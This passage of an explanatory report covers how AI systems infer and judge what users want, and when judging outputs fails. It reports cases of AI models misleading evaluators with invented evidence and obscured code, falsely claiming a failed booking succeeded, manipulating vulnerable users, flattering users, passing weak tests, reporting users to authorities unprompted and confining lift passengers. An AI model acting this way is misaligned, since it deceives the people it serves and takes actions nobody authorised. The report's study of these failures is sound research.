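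Barnett accepted the distinction and said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about people's values. His claim was only about the function, which is the part of the dispute that concerns specification. Whether a system will pursue the outcomes that the function scores highly is a question about training and motivation, and we can't answer it by writing a better description of what we want.

Barnett's case about specification is good for outcomes that nearly everyone judges alike. It is weaker for the strange outcomes a powerful optimiser might find, because a model that judges ordinary cases well may score some of those wrongly, as the learned reward models did under over-optimisation. It also applies little to personal taste, such as how many sights a day suit Ruth, because a model needs evidence about her to judge that.

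### What perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a system could work out what a person wants if it knew her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. Such a system could learn nothing more by watching her.

To do so, it would have to separate two things it can't observe. One is her reward function R, which represents what she wants. The other is her planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The evidence tells the system only that together they produce her policy π:

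p(R) = π.

By their Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof is short because one can always choose a planner that ignores R and produces π.

Suppose Ruth booked full days on every earlier holiday. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | What she books |
|---|---|---|
| Full days | Picks what serves her wants best | Full days |
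| Restful days | Underestimates how tiring a full day is | Full days |
| Restful days | Picks what serves her wants worst | Full days |
| Nothing in particular | Books full days whatever she wants | Full days |

All four predict her bookings perfectly, but they imply different ways of helping her. If the first is true, the system should fill her days, and if the second is, it should suggest a slower plan than she would choose herself. More bookings can't show which is true. Asking her doesn't automatically settle it either, because her answers are also behavior, and the system would have to assume how well they reflect what she wants.

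Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two rows. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The third row's program is hardly longer than the first's, because it only adds two minus signs, one reversing what Ruth wants and the other reversing how she chooses. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. The fourth row is among the simplest explanations possible.

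The explanation in the second row is the most believable and probably the most complicated, since it has to include when and how badly Ruth misjudges her tiredness. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the others, and they support this with examples of how intricate human biases are. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that gives the sensible explanation a very short name.

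Without further assumptions, the system can't rule out a large loss, even by being cautious. Suppose a day Ruth loves is worth 1 and a day she hates is worth −1, so the worst mistake loses 2. If the system has no information about which she prefers, its most cautious option is to toss a coin, and its expected loss is still 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind, which is that whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

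People nevertheless interpret one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which behaviour is sensible and which is a mistake, and call these normative assumptions. A language model probably absorbs many of them from human writing, which is full of remarks about other people's mistakes. Developers who rely on them are still making an assumption, and it won't suit everyone. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

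The theorem limits what a system can infer about Ruth's wants, but not how well it can predict her verdicts. A system that only needs a plan she will accept never has to choose between the four rows. Showing her drafts doesn't remove the limit, because her reactions to them are more behaviour. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer interaction to prediction. With either, someone has to decide which of Ruth's reactions to treat as mistakes.

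### Targets that form during the work

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the reward function as hidden but fixed. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that some tasks have no fixed target to infer. They use "target" to mean whatever determines what counts as success, which is close to what "standard" means here.

They accept that people will drop out of much work as AI improves, including tasks with a clear goal from the start, such as formatting references or transcribing speech. They also accept that people may want to stay involved for other reasons, as when a physician takes responsibility for a treatment or a student works through a proof to learn. Their main argument is that some goals become definite only when a person engages with actual outputs. This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak or on the value of taking part.

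Interaction can reveal a target that someone already had but couldn't express. A researcher may know what a paper contributes but find the words only by comparing drafts. Interaction can also refine a target, as when "persuasive" comes to mean clear, rigorous and accessible. Finally, it can constitute a target by forming or replacing the standard itself. In their example, a designer starts out wanting a minimalist look and, after exploring several designs, judges them by accessibility instead. In this report's terms, a revealed target is an unstated requirement or a tacit standard, while refined and constituted targets belong with unformed standards.

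Another of their examples is a user who asks for an image of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter picture changes only the image, while asking for several rough versions from different angles before any polishing changes the procedure. After seeing some images, the user may also realise that they want "a warm, quiet neighborhood cafe". They then judge the earlier images by a different standard, even though those may have been excellent pictures of a modern coffee shop.

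Fourati and colleagues express this as an update rule:

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ).

Here Gₜ₊₁ is the target after the next round, and Hₜ is the history so far. The history includes earlier targets and outputs, what the person and the system did, how the person judged the results, and influences that nobody recorded, such as a lapse of attention. Φ is whatever process turns this history into the next target. If the target were fixed, every later G would equal the first, G₀.

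The rule expresses the thesis but is not evidence for it. Fourati and colleagues place no conditions on Φ, so the rule also covers a person whose target never changes. A target that depends on history can also be predictable, since a system that knew Φ and could foresee the history could calculate what target the person would end up with.

### Was the target there all along?

The user may have preferred cosy cafés for years and only needed to see one. Fourati and colleagues agree that this is true in some cases, where better inference could save much of the back-and-forth. They think the objection that prediction could replace interaction is weaker for refined and constituted targets, because the person began with only a broad direction or with a different standard.

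A defender of hidden preferences can answer as Simonson did about pillows. The designer may always have been disposed to care about accessibility once somebody drew her attention to it. The defender can redescribe any change of mind this way, so such examples can't settle whether the preference was already there.

Whether the designer already had her preference or formed it by looking at designs matters only if her final standard depends on which designs she happened to see. If she would have ended up caring about accessibility whichever reasonable designs she looked at, it does little harm to say that she preferred it all along, and a good predictor could act on that. If other designs would have led her to a lasting preference for something else, there was no single hidden preference for a system to find, because her dispositions could have led to either result.

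### Predicting the path or the result

A more ambitious system might forecast every change in a person's standard, including the effects of the drafts along the way. Fourati and colleagues reply that even small uncertainties ruin such a forecast. In their simplest model the target is either 0 or 1, and in each round it switches with a small probability ε, for reasons the system can't observe beforehand. The best forecast of one round is right with probability 1 − ε, so the chance of getting all T rounds right is at most

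(1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a system has a 95% chance of predicting each round correctly, it will get every round right about 36% of the time over 20 rounds and 0.6% of the time over 100.

Ruth needs a good plan, not a record of every opinion she would have held on the way to it. In the same model, a system can be right about the final target but wrong about the path, because two switches cancel out. If it predicts that the target after 20 rounds will be the same as at the start, it is right 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. But there are only two possible targets, so the system could prepare an output for each and be sure that one matched.

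The model also lets the target drift any distance from where it started. Suppose instead that Ruth's ideal number of sights a day shifts randomly with each plan she reads, but each plan also brings it a fifth of the way back towards three. If the random shift is typically about 0.3 of a sight, her ideal will end up between two and four about 95% of the time. A plan with three sights a day would then be a good bet from the start, even though nobody could forecast exactly how her ideal would change.

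Fourati and colleagues claim only that exact reconstruction can be impossible, and they acknowledge that a system could still predict how likely each path is. They add that some targets never settle, so they have no endpoint to predict. This may be true of a scientist's research or a painter's work, but Ruth has to book by a certain date, and the system could try to predict the standard she will have then.

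They also distinguish a target that has stopped changing from one that the person endorses. Ruth might stop revising because she is sick of reading plans, so a system that accurately predicts where she would stop could predict a plan she doesn't much like. It would do better to predict which plan she will still be happy with after the trip.

Prediction has a more basic problem if Ruth's standard depends on which draft she sees first. Suppose a busy first draft would lead her to decide that the trip is for seeing Portugal, a quiet one would lead her to decide that it is for spending time with her father, and she would be equally content with either decision afterwards. Even perfect prediction wouldn't determine which plan to make, because she hasn't yet decided what the trip is for, and that will depend on the draft she sees first. The predictor could pick a plan for some other reason, or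 show her both and let her choose.

### Can one message do the work?

Fourati and colleagues also argue that a correct forecast might not satisfy the person. If the system foresees the change of mind about the coffee shop and produces the neighbourhood café straight away, they say, the user may reject it because the user hasn't yet made the comparisons that would have made it appealing.

They give no evidence that this happens, and it probably varies. Some people would see the café and immediately prefer it to what they had asked for. But a plan with two sights a day might look lazy to Ruth until she has read one with seven. A good predictor would foresee that too, and could show her the overfull plan first.

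The last objection Fourati and colleagues consider is that a system could replace the interaction by presenting the predicted result with an argument that convinces the person to accept it. They answer that an argument that changes how someone judges the result is part of forming the target, so the interaction still takes place, "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

This reply makes the thesis very hard to refute, because it in effect defines a constituted target as one that interaction forms. No experiment could then show a constituted target forming without interaction. If a user needs thirty drafts, the interaction was necessary, and if one explanation is enough, that also counts as interaction. If the user accepts the café on sight, a defender can say that the target was merely revealed, or that looking at the picture formed it.

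The narrower claim that people must go through several rounds in which they can change direction could turn out to be false. Fourati and colleagues give it up when they say that the exchange need not be long or take the form of a dialogue. However much AI improves, people might then still need to take part, but only by reading one paragraph, which is much less than their phrase "co-construction" suggests.

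Compression has a drawback even when it works. While Ruth is reacting to drafts, she can object to something the system didn't expect and take the plan in another direction. She has less chance to do this if the system chooses the outcome first and then looks for the message most likely to lead her to it, and the most effective message may be manipulative. Fourati and colleagues want people to remain able to inspect, contest and redirect such influence. That is a good reason to prefer a longer exchange, but it concerns who ought to decide, and it would apply even if the system predicted perfectly. It therefore rests on the value of taking part, which their main argument was meant not to rely on.

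### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't assess some options at all until they have tried them. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like. You therefore can't compare that life with your present one. Your friends' enthusiasm is also weak evidence, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

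In a talk about the book, Paul gives the example of the durian, which some people call the king of fruits and others find repulsive. Someone who has never eaten one can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste they prefer. Tasting it teaches them something but leaves the rest of their life as it was. Having a first child can also change what a person cares about. Paul recommends basing choices like that on whether you want to discover who you will become.

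Her argument is about what people can know from their own point of view. An observer, such as an AI system, could predict that Ruth will enjoy durian without knowing what it tastes like, by comparing her tastes with those of thousands of people who have tried it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that even the person choosing can estimate the value of such an experience beforehand.

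The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several ways of doing this. Someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can reasonably guess what one looks like from green and red ones. Ruth could use her holidays with friends, or weekends at her father's house, in the same way.

The philosopher Sarah Moss points to a limit on learning from other people. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain her view, half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. So a woman who may decline one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. The same problem arises if a system has data on how most people felt about travelling with an ageing parent but not on whether Ruth is like them. This matters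 less for a first draft than for an irreversible choice, because the system can present the draft as its best guess and Ruth can correct it.

Paul allows that people could decide by statistics about others, but she finds this unsatisfying because people want to choose by what the new life would be like for them. This hardly matters with a durian, since Ruth can take a bite. But some experiences change what a person cares about. A perfect observer might correctly predict that Ruth would be glad to have become a vampire, but that would be the vampire's opinion, and the human Ruth has to decide. As with the two first drafts, the observer can predict the verdict of each future version of Ruth but can't determine from those predictions whose verdict should count.

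### The proposed experiment

Fourati and colleagues suggest a way to look for targets that form through interaction, but they haven't carried it out. An AI assistant would propose charts to communicate a scientific result and revise them using experts' feedback. Researchers would track changes in both the charts and the experts' criteria, for instance whether an expert who first wanted simplicity came to care more about accessibility.

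Fourati and colleagues list several signs to look for. Experts might rewrite their stated requirements, or come to prefer charts they had earlier ranked lower. The course of the session might predict an expert's final standard better than the first description did. Experts who began with similar aims might also end up with different ones after seeing different sequences of charts (path dependence). They warn that none of these signs is enough by itself, because incomplete descriptions and ordinary changes of mind can produce the same signs.

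Path dependence is the most informative sign, because the others would also appear if people had fixed standards that they described badly at first. Fourati and colleagues say that on the usual view of elicitation, the final target should be largely recoverable from the user's first description. This makes the usual view too easy to refute. Someone who believes in fixed but tacit standards would expect the first description to miss a great deal and each reaction to reveal more.

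Researchers should assign the sequences of charts at random, as with the first batches in the experiment on overfitting, and show every expert the final charts from all the groups at the end. Experts may finish with different charts only because each stopped at the first one that seemed good enough. If they then agree, the sequences limited which charts they knew about but did not give them different standards. If each group still defends its own criteria some weeks later, the sequence probably helped form those criteria.

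A further comparison would test whether prediction can replace the exchange. Before the sessions, a model would predict which chart each expert would settle on. Some experts would receive only the predicted chart, others would receive it with an explanation, and the rest would go through the full session. All would rate their charts that day and again after using them. If the experts who received only the predicted chart were as satisfied as the others, the session would have been unnecessary for this task. If they were less satisfied but the explanation closed the gap, one message would have been enough. If only the full session produced charts that people still liked after using them, that would be the first direct support for the narrower claim about several rounds.

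## When does judging outputs fail?

The experiment with charts would measure success by experts' ratings of the results. Much of AI training also relies on people's judgments, as do many plans for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. These plans assume that people can judge work they couldn't have produced themselves.

Jan Leike defended this assumption under the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation" while he was working at OpenAI on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He proposed in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that AI systems should eventually do most of this research while people concentrate on checking it.

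Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution by looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Wei also uses this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

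The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 63% of them, and two committees can also both accept a paper that is wrong.

Leike expects people to need help judging outputs on harder tasks. In his plan, recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the next system's outputs. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a program too long for a person to check reliably. If a model points to a possible bug, the person can check whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it themselves.

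He also names exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory. Evaluation is even harder if the system has hidden a fault on purpose, or if the code is too risky to run before someone reviews it.

### How much does a judge have to notice?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the exceptions are the norm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers things he has bought, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one at random, he would usually find it bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

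The discussion below his post adds harder cases. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, the product fails, and the worker who made the yellow connector can't tell whether the connector caused the failure. Someone who reads a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery can look for obvious errors, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the claim is true. A customer who receives a large piece of code could verify it against an exact description of what it should do, but writing that description may take as much work as writing the code.

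These cases show that evaluation can be hard, but Leike claims only that it is easier than generation. Ruth might buy a refrigerator without noticing that its compressor will keep her awake, but choosing one is still much easier for her than building one. Whether she should delegate, however, depends on how much harm the faults she misses will do.

Supporters of assisted evaluation can reply that help only has to make judges better than they would be alone. Suppose a program has ten serious faults, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each one alone and an 80% chance with an AI assistant. With the assistant, the reviewer misses two faults on average instead of five. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all ten rises from 0.1% to about 11%. This is a large improvement, but it isn't enough if a single missed fault would be disastrous.

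A reviewer can also reject anything they can't check, as Leike recommends. This protects them, but it also means losing good work. If a model's code relies on a number being prime and the model can't give evidence that it is, the reviewer has to reject the code even if the model is right.

The disagreement also mixes two tasks. Judging a Sudoku solution means checking it against known rules. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves a buyer's long-term values is different. As noted in the discussion of Wentworth's post, she couldn't verify even a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was best for her, because she doesn't understand her values well enough to check the proof's assumptions.

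Ruth can check in a minute whether a plan costs less than €2,000, but help with finding faults won't settle what the trip is for. A judge can be misled about whether an output meets their standard, and if that standard is still forming, they can also be led towards a different one.

### When the judge misses the fault

Training a model on people's approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make its wrong answers harder to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had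 up to ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena.

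| Training signal | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first training signal, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

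Training made the question-answering model better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up economic statistics. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

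Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the training signal caused the problem, not the training method. The evaluators hadn't become careless either, since they spent as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones.

The percentages come from tests of 2023 models with about seven billion parameters, judged by evaluators under strict time limits, so they don't apply directly to current systems or to experts who aren't rushed. A stronger model would give more correct answers, but it might also argue more persuasively for its wrong ones.

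One possible remedy is to look for deception inside the model. An existing detection method recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had trained to write them. Wen and colleagues found that a similar method did little better than guessing on their own models. Faults that researchers plant may therefore be a poor guide to faults that arise in ordinary training.

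The evidence for giving judges AI assistance is better. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. He adds that the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were, so the result may not extend to work beyond the judges' own ability. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Leike suggests measuring assistance by making some answers deliberately worse and counting how often judges notice, but the failure of the detection method is a reason to also use errors that training has produced.

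### When a test stands in for the judge

People are too slow to judge every output in training, so developers often use automatic tests. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because they had noticed that people judging a program wrote only two or three simple tests for it.

These two tests agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but they were a poor measure of correctness. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the evaluator caught a program from the original model that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests for its problem, but missed one from the trained model that passed only 26.8%.

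Better tests help where the tests really define success. Wen and colleagues trained for actual correctness by rewarding programs only if they passed the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Better tests help less with qualities that are hard to test, such as whether another programmer can understand the code.

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, and a system solves one if its change to the code passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a detail that the problem description could have stated but didn't.

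The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models had failed. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not tests that are too lenient.

Someone has to read the work that passes a test to find out whether the test is too lenient. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this with code that an AI agent had written for open-source projects. Some of the agent's solutions passed the projects' tests, but none of those was ready for the projects to adopt without further work. They had problems such as missing documentation, too few tests of their own, and untidy code. Newer agents may write tidier code, but passing a test still gives no evidence about qualities the test doesn't measure.

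Developers who use tests can therefore have people read a random sample of both the passes and the failures. If reviewers read 40 passing programs and find 12 unfit to use, about 30% of the passes are probably unfit, and the reviewers' reasons may suggest new tests. Developers should draw a fresh sample after each round of training, because the system may learn to pass the new tests while keeping the underlying fault. Reviewers can still miss faults for the same reasons as the evaluators in the experiment.

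### When the system changes the standard

A system can also get better verdicts by changing what the judge wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by treating a person's reward function as part of the world the system acts on. Each action can affect both what happens and how the person will score what happens next.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so he scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 with the original Bob, and that he would score every conspiracy theory at −100, including those shown to his later self. The totals are then:

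| Conspiracy theories shown | Total, scored by Bob as he is at each step | Total, scored by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's score at each moment should therefore change him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement have an objective much like this, because they add up clicks from a user whose tastes may be changing.

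The obvious alternatives have problems too. If the system always uses the original Bob's scores, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, it will try to keep him one, even if he later starts to lose interest. If only his final scores count, the system has even more reason to change him, because his early objections no longer matter. Planning only one step ahead prevents the damage to Bob, but it can encourage clickbait, which attracts users now and loses their trust later.

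Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits harmful influence in some case or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied with the result as if the system had done nothing. This rules out showing Bob anything. It would also rule out much help, since people often resist something at first and are later glad of it.

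We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates his first run and loves the later ones. A system that persuades him to take up running could produce the same table, but many people would call that good advice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in their own examples can also seem desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same.

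The model proves that such an incentive can exist, but it doesn't show that current systems act on it. It also assumes the system can already predict how Bob will change, which a real system would have to learn to do.

### Training on users' approval

Experiments with simulated users show how a system might learn to exploit the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

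When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error. This is another case of a judge missing a fault. The model also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which comes closer to changing what they want.

In another test, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the conversation more highly, which they concede is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Its advice thus helped produce the enjoyment that raised its ratings.

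They also varied how many users were vulnerable. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. A developer who read 20 conversations at random would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both groups gave good ratings.

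The remedies only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI later said it had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these changes had together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

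People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went by the more favourable results. The two reactions are compatible, because someone can enjoy each flattering answer and still not want an assistant that always flatters. A thumbs-up button records only whether they liked a particular answer.

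OpenAI restored the earlier version and said it would test for flattery before future releases and give more weight to testers' impressions. These are sensible responses to a misleading signal, though we can't tell from this incident how well they work. Many users complained about the flattery, which suggests that the update hadn't changed their standards.

### Influence and manipulation

If a system can't avoid affecting what people want, its developers might limit the effect. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that a system should try to improve people's lives only within certain limits on how it changes them.

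One limit concerns the size of the change. Let Δ(t) be the distance between what the person would be expected to want at step t after using the system and what they would be expected to want under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The system must keep the sum of these distances within a budget B and each distance below a cap δ:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

Suppose Ruth's baseline is four sights a day, the number she would want if she planned the trip with a guidebook. Over four of the system's drafts, her ideal falls to 3.7, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.0. The distances from the baseline are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which add up to 2.7. That total is within a budget of 3, but from the second draft on, each distance exceeds a cap of 0.5.

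Kanwal and Tran mean the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they are from the baseline. Ruth's ideal exceeded the cap even though it never moved by more than 0.3 at a time, while a sudden jump of 0.5 would have been allowed. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If Ruth were happy with three sights a day and read one more draft, the total would rise to 3.7 and exceed the budget, even though her preferences hadn't changed. Designers could fix the cap by limiting how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

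The choice of baseline also matters. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor, because a student who learned nothing would be a poor model. They also accept that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline for someone with an addiction.

Their other limits concern the kind of change. The system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate, or leave them regretting the result. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. One limit wouldn't be enough. For example, Bob has no regrets as a conspiracy theorist, so the rule about regret permits what the system did to him, although the rule about beliefs forbids it if the theories are false.

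The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it. They leave open how to measure a person's preferences, how large the budget should be, and who would decide.

They say that influence is natural and unavoidable, but not exactly where it becomes manipulation. The size of the change it causes is a poor guide. If the system truthfully tells Ruth that a museum has 200 steps and no lift, she might replan the whole week around her father's hip, but that is ordinary advice. If it falsely tells her that a hotel has one room left, that is manipulation, even if she only books a day sooner.

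Looking at how the influence works is more useful. Advice gives people accurate reasons that they can examine and reject, while manipulation typically relies on saying something false, hiding something relevant, or exploiting a weakness such as loneliness. One way to check is to tell Ruth afterwards what the system did and why, and ask whether she still accepts the change in her plans. She would probably stand by her decision about the museum but resent the lie about the room.

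This check fails if the system has changed a person as much as it changed Bob, because that person would approve of everything it did. Someone who hasn't been through the same exchange would have to examine what the system told the person and what it left out. Williams and colleagues used a filtering model in a similar role in their experiments, and its mixed results suggest that an outside judge can also miss the subtler cases.

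## What has to be settled before the system acts?

An outside judge can examine an action only after the system has taken it. If Ruth's assistant buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong week, even a perfect judgement of the purchase won't get her money back. Some things must be decided in advance for four reasons: to prevent harm that nobody can undo, to set what the system is allowed to do, to let the people affected know the rules, and to treat similar cases alike. Some of these aims require a detailed rule, while a default such as "stop and ask" largely meets others.

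### Harm that nobody can undo

A default often works when the harm would fall on the person giving the instructions. If Ruth's assistant asks her before any step it can't reverse, she doesn't have to list every irreversible mistake it could make. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants to clear out old promotional emails. The model should offer to archive them instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

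This works only if the system recognises which steps are irreversible. Suppose a project has ten such steps and the system has a 95% chance of recognising each one. If these chances are independent, it has a 40% chance of taking at least one without asking. A short list of actions that always need approval, such as payments and deletions, lowers the risk because the system has less to judge. A limit on how far the system can go between reviews helps for a similar reason.

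Checking with the user doesn't protect other people from harm, because someone who wants help making a bomb will confirm the request. These cases need a prohibition that the user can't lift and that is specific enough for the system to apply without asking. OpenAI calls its highest prohibitions root-level rules, and tells its models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict.

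But inaction isn't always safe. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The model learned from earlier passengers that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. A rule to stop when in doubt might not have helped, since a lift that stops between floors also traps its passengers. Designers have to decide beforehand what a safe stop is for each kind of system. For a lift, it might mean going to the nearest floor and opening the doors.

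### What the system has permission to do

People can be glad of something they never authorised. If the assistant writes to Ruth's father about his hip, she may like the resulting plan and still object that the assistant had no right to contact him. Permission also matters to others when the assistant acts. A hotel that accepts a booking wants to know then that Ruth will honour it, even if she later dislikes the room.

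OpenAI requires the user and the model to share a "scope of autonomy", which sets out which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking, the model proposes a budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations, and asks the user to confirm. Every scope must include a time at which the model stops unless the user renews the scope. The scope also binds any agents the model delegates to, and the model may not exceed it even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

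To give permission, the user therefore has to set exact terms for a few things, such as money, time, tools and contacts, and have the system ask about everything else by default. The user doesn't have to describe a good result. Ruth can authorise €2,000 of bookings before she knows how many sights a day she wants.

Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4 shows what can happen when this isn't settled. The model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it judged that they were doing something "egregiously immoral", although Anthropic hadn't explicitly built in this behaviour. He and colleagues compare it with an early Anthropic principle that favoured responses "less risky for humanity in the long run". A model could interpret that principle as a reason to act against an individual user, though they say it is hard to show that it caused the behaviour.

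If a model reported a user who really had committed a serious crime, many people might approve afterwards. Their approval wouldn't show that the model had the authority to make the report, and in another case the model might accuse someone innocent. OpenAI forbids its models to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. Instead, the company runs automated monitoring and may refer serious threats to the police after a person has reviewed them. A general aim of preventing harm wouldn't be enough for a model to work out this detailed rule about who decides.

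### Rules that others can rely on

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour. One group of researchers suggests that AI developers adopt a similar test, and criticises principles that tell a model to choose the "most acceptable" response. Such a principle does little to help people affected by the model's decisions predict what it will do.

"Stop and ask" is also of little use to outsiders, because they don't know whom the system will ask or what the answer will be. Suppose a hotel owner suspects that Ruth's assistant favours hotels that pay its developer. He can't tell from one recommendation, since the recommended hotel may be better than his. If there were a published rule against such favouritism, he would know what to expect and have grounds for a complaint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that a public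 target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or intended.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that it stays in force. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* objects that, unless a company commits to keep publishing the full text, it could later keep the real version secret without breaking any promise. It could also apply different rules to a more powerful model that it uses only internally.

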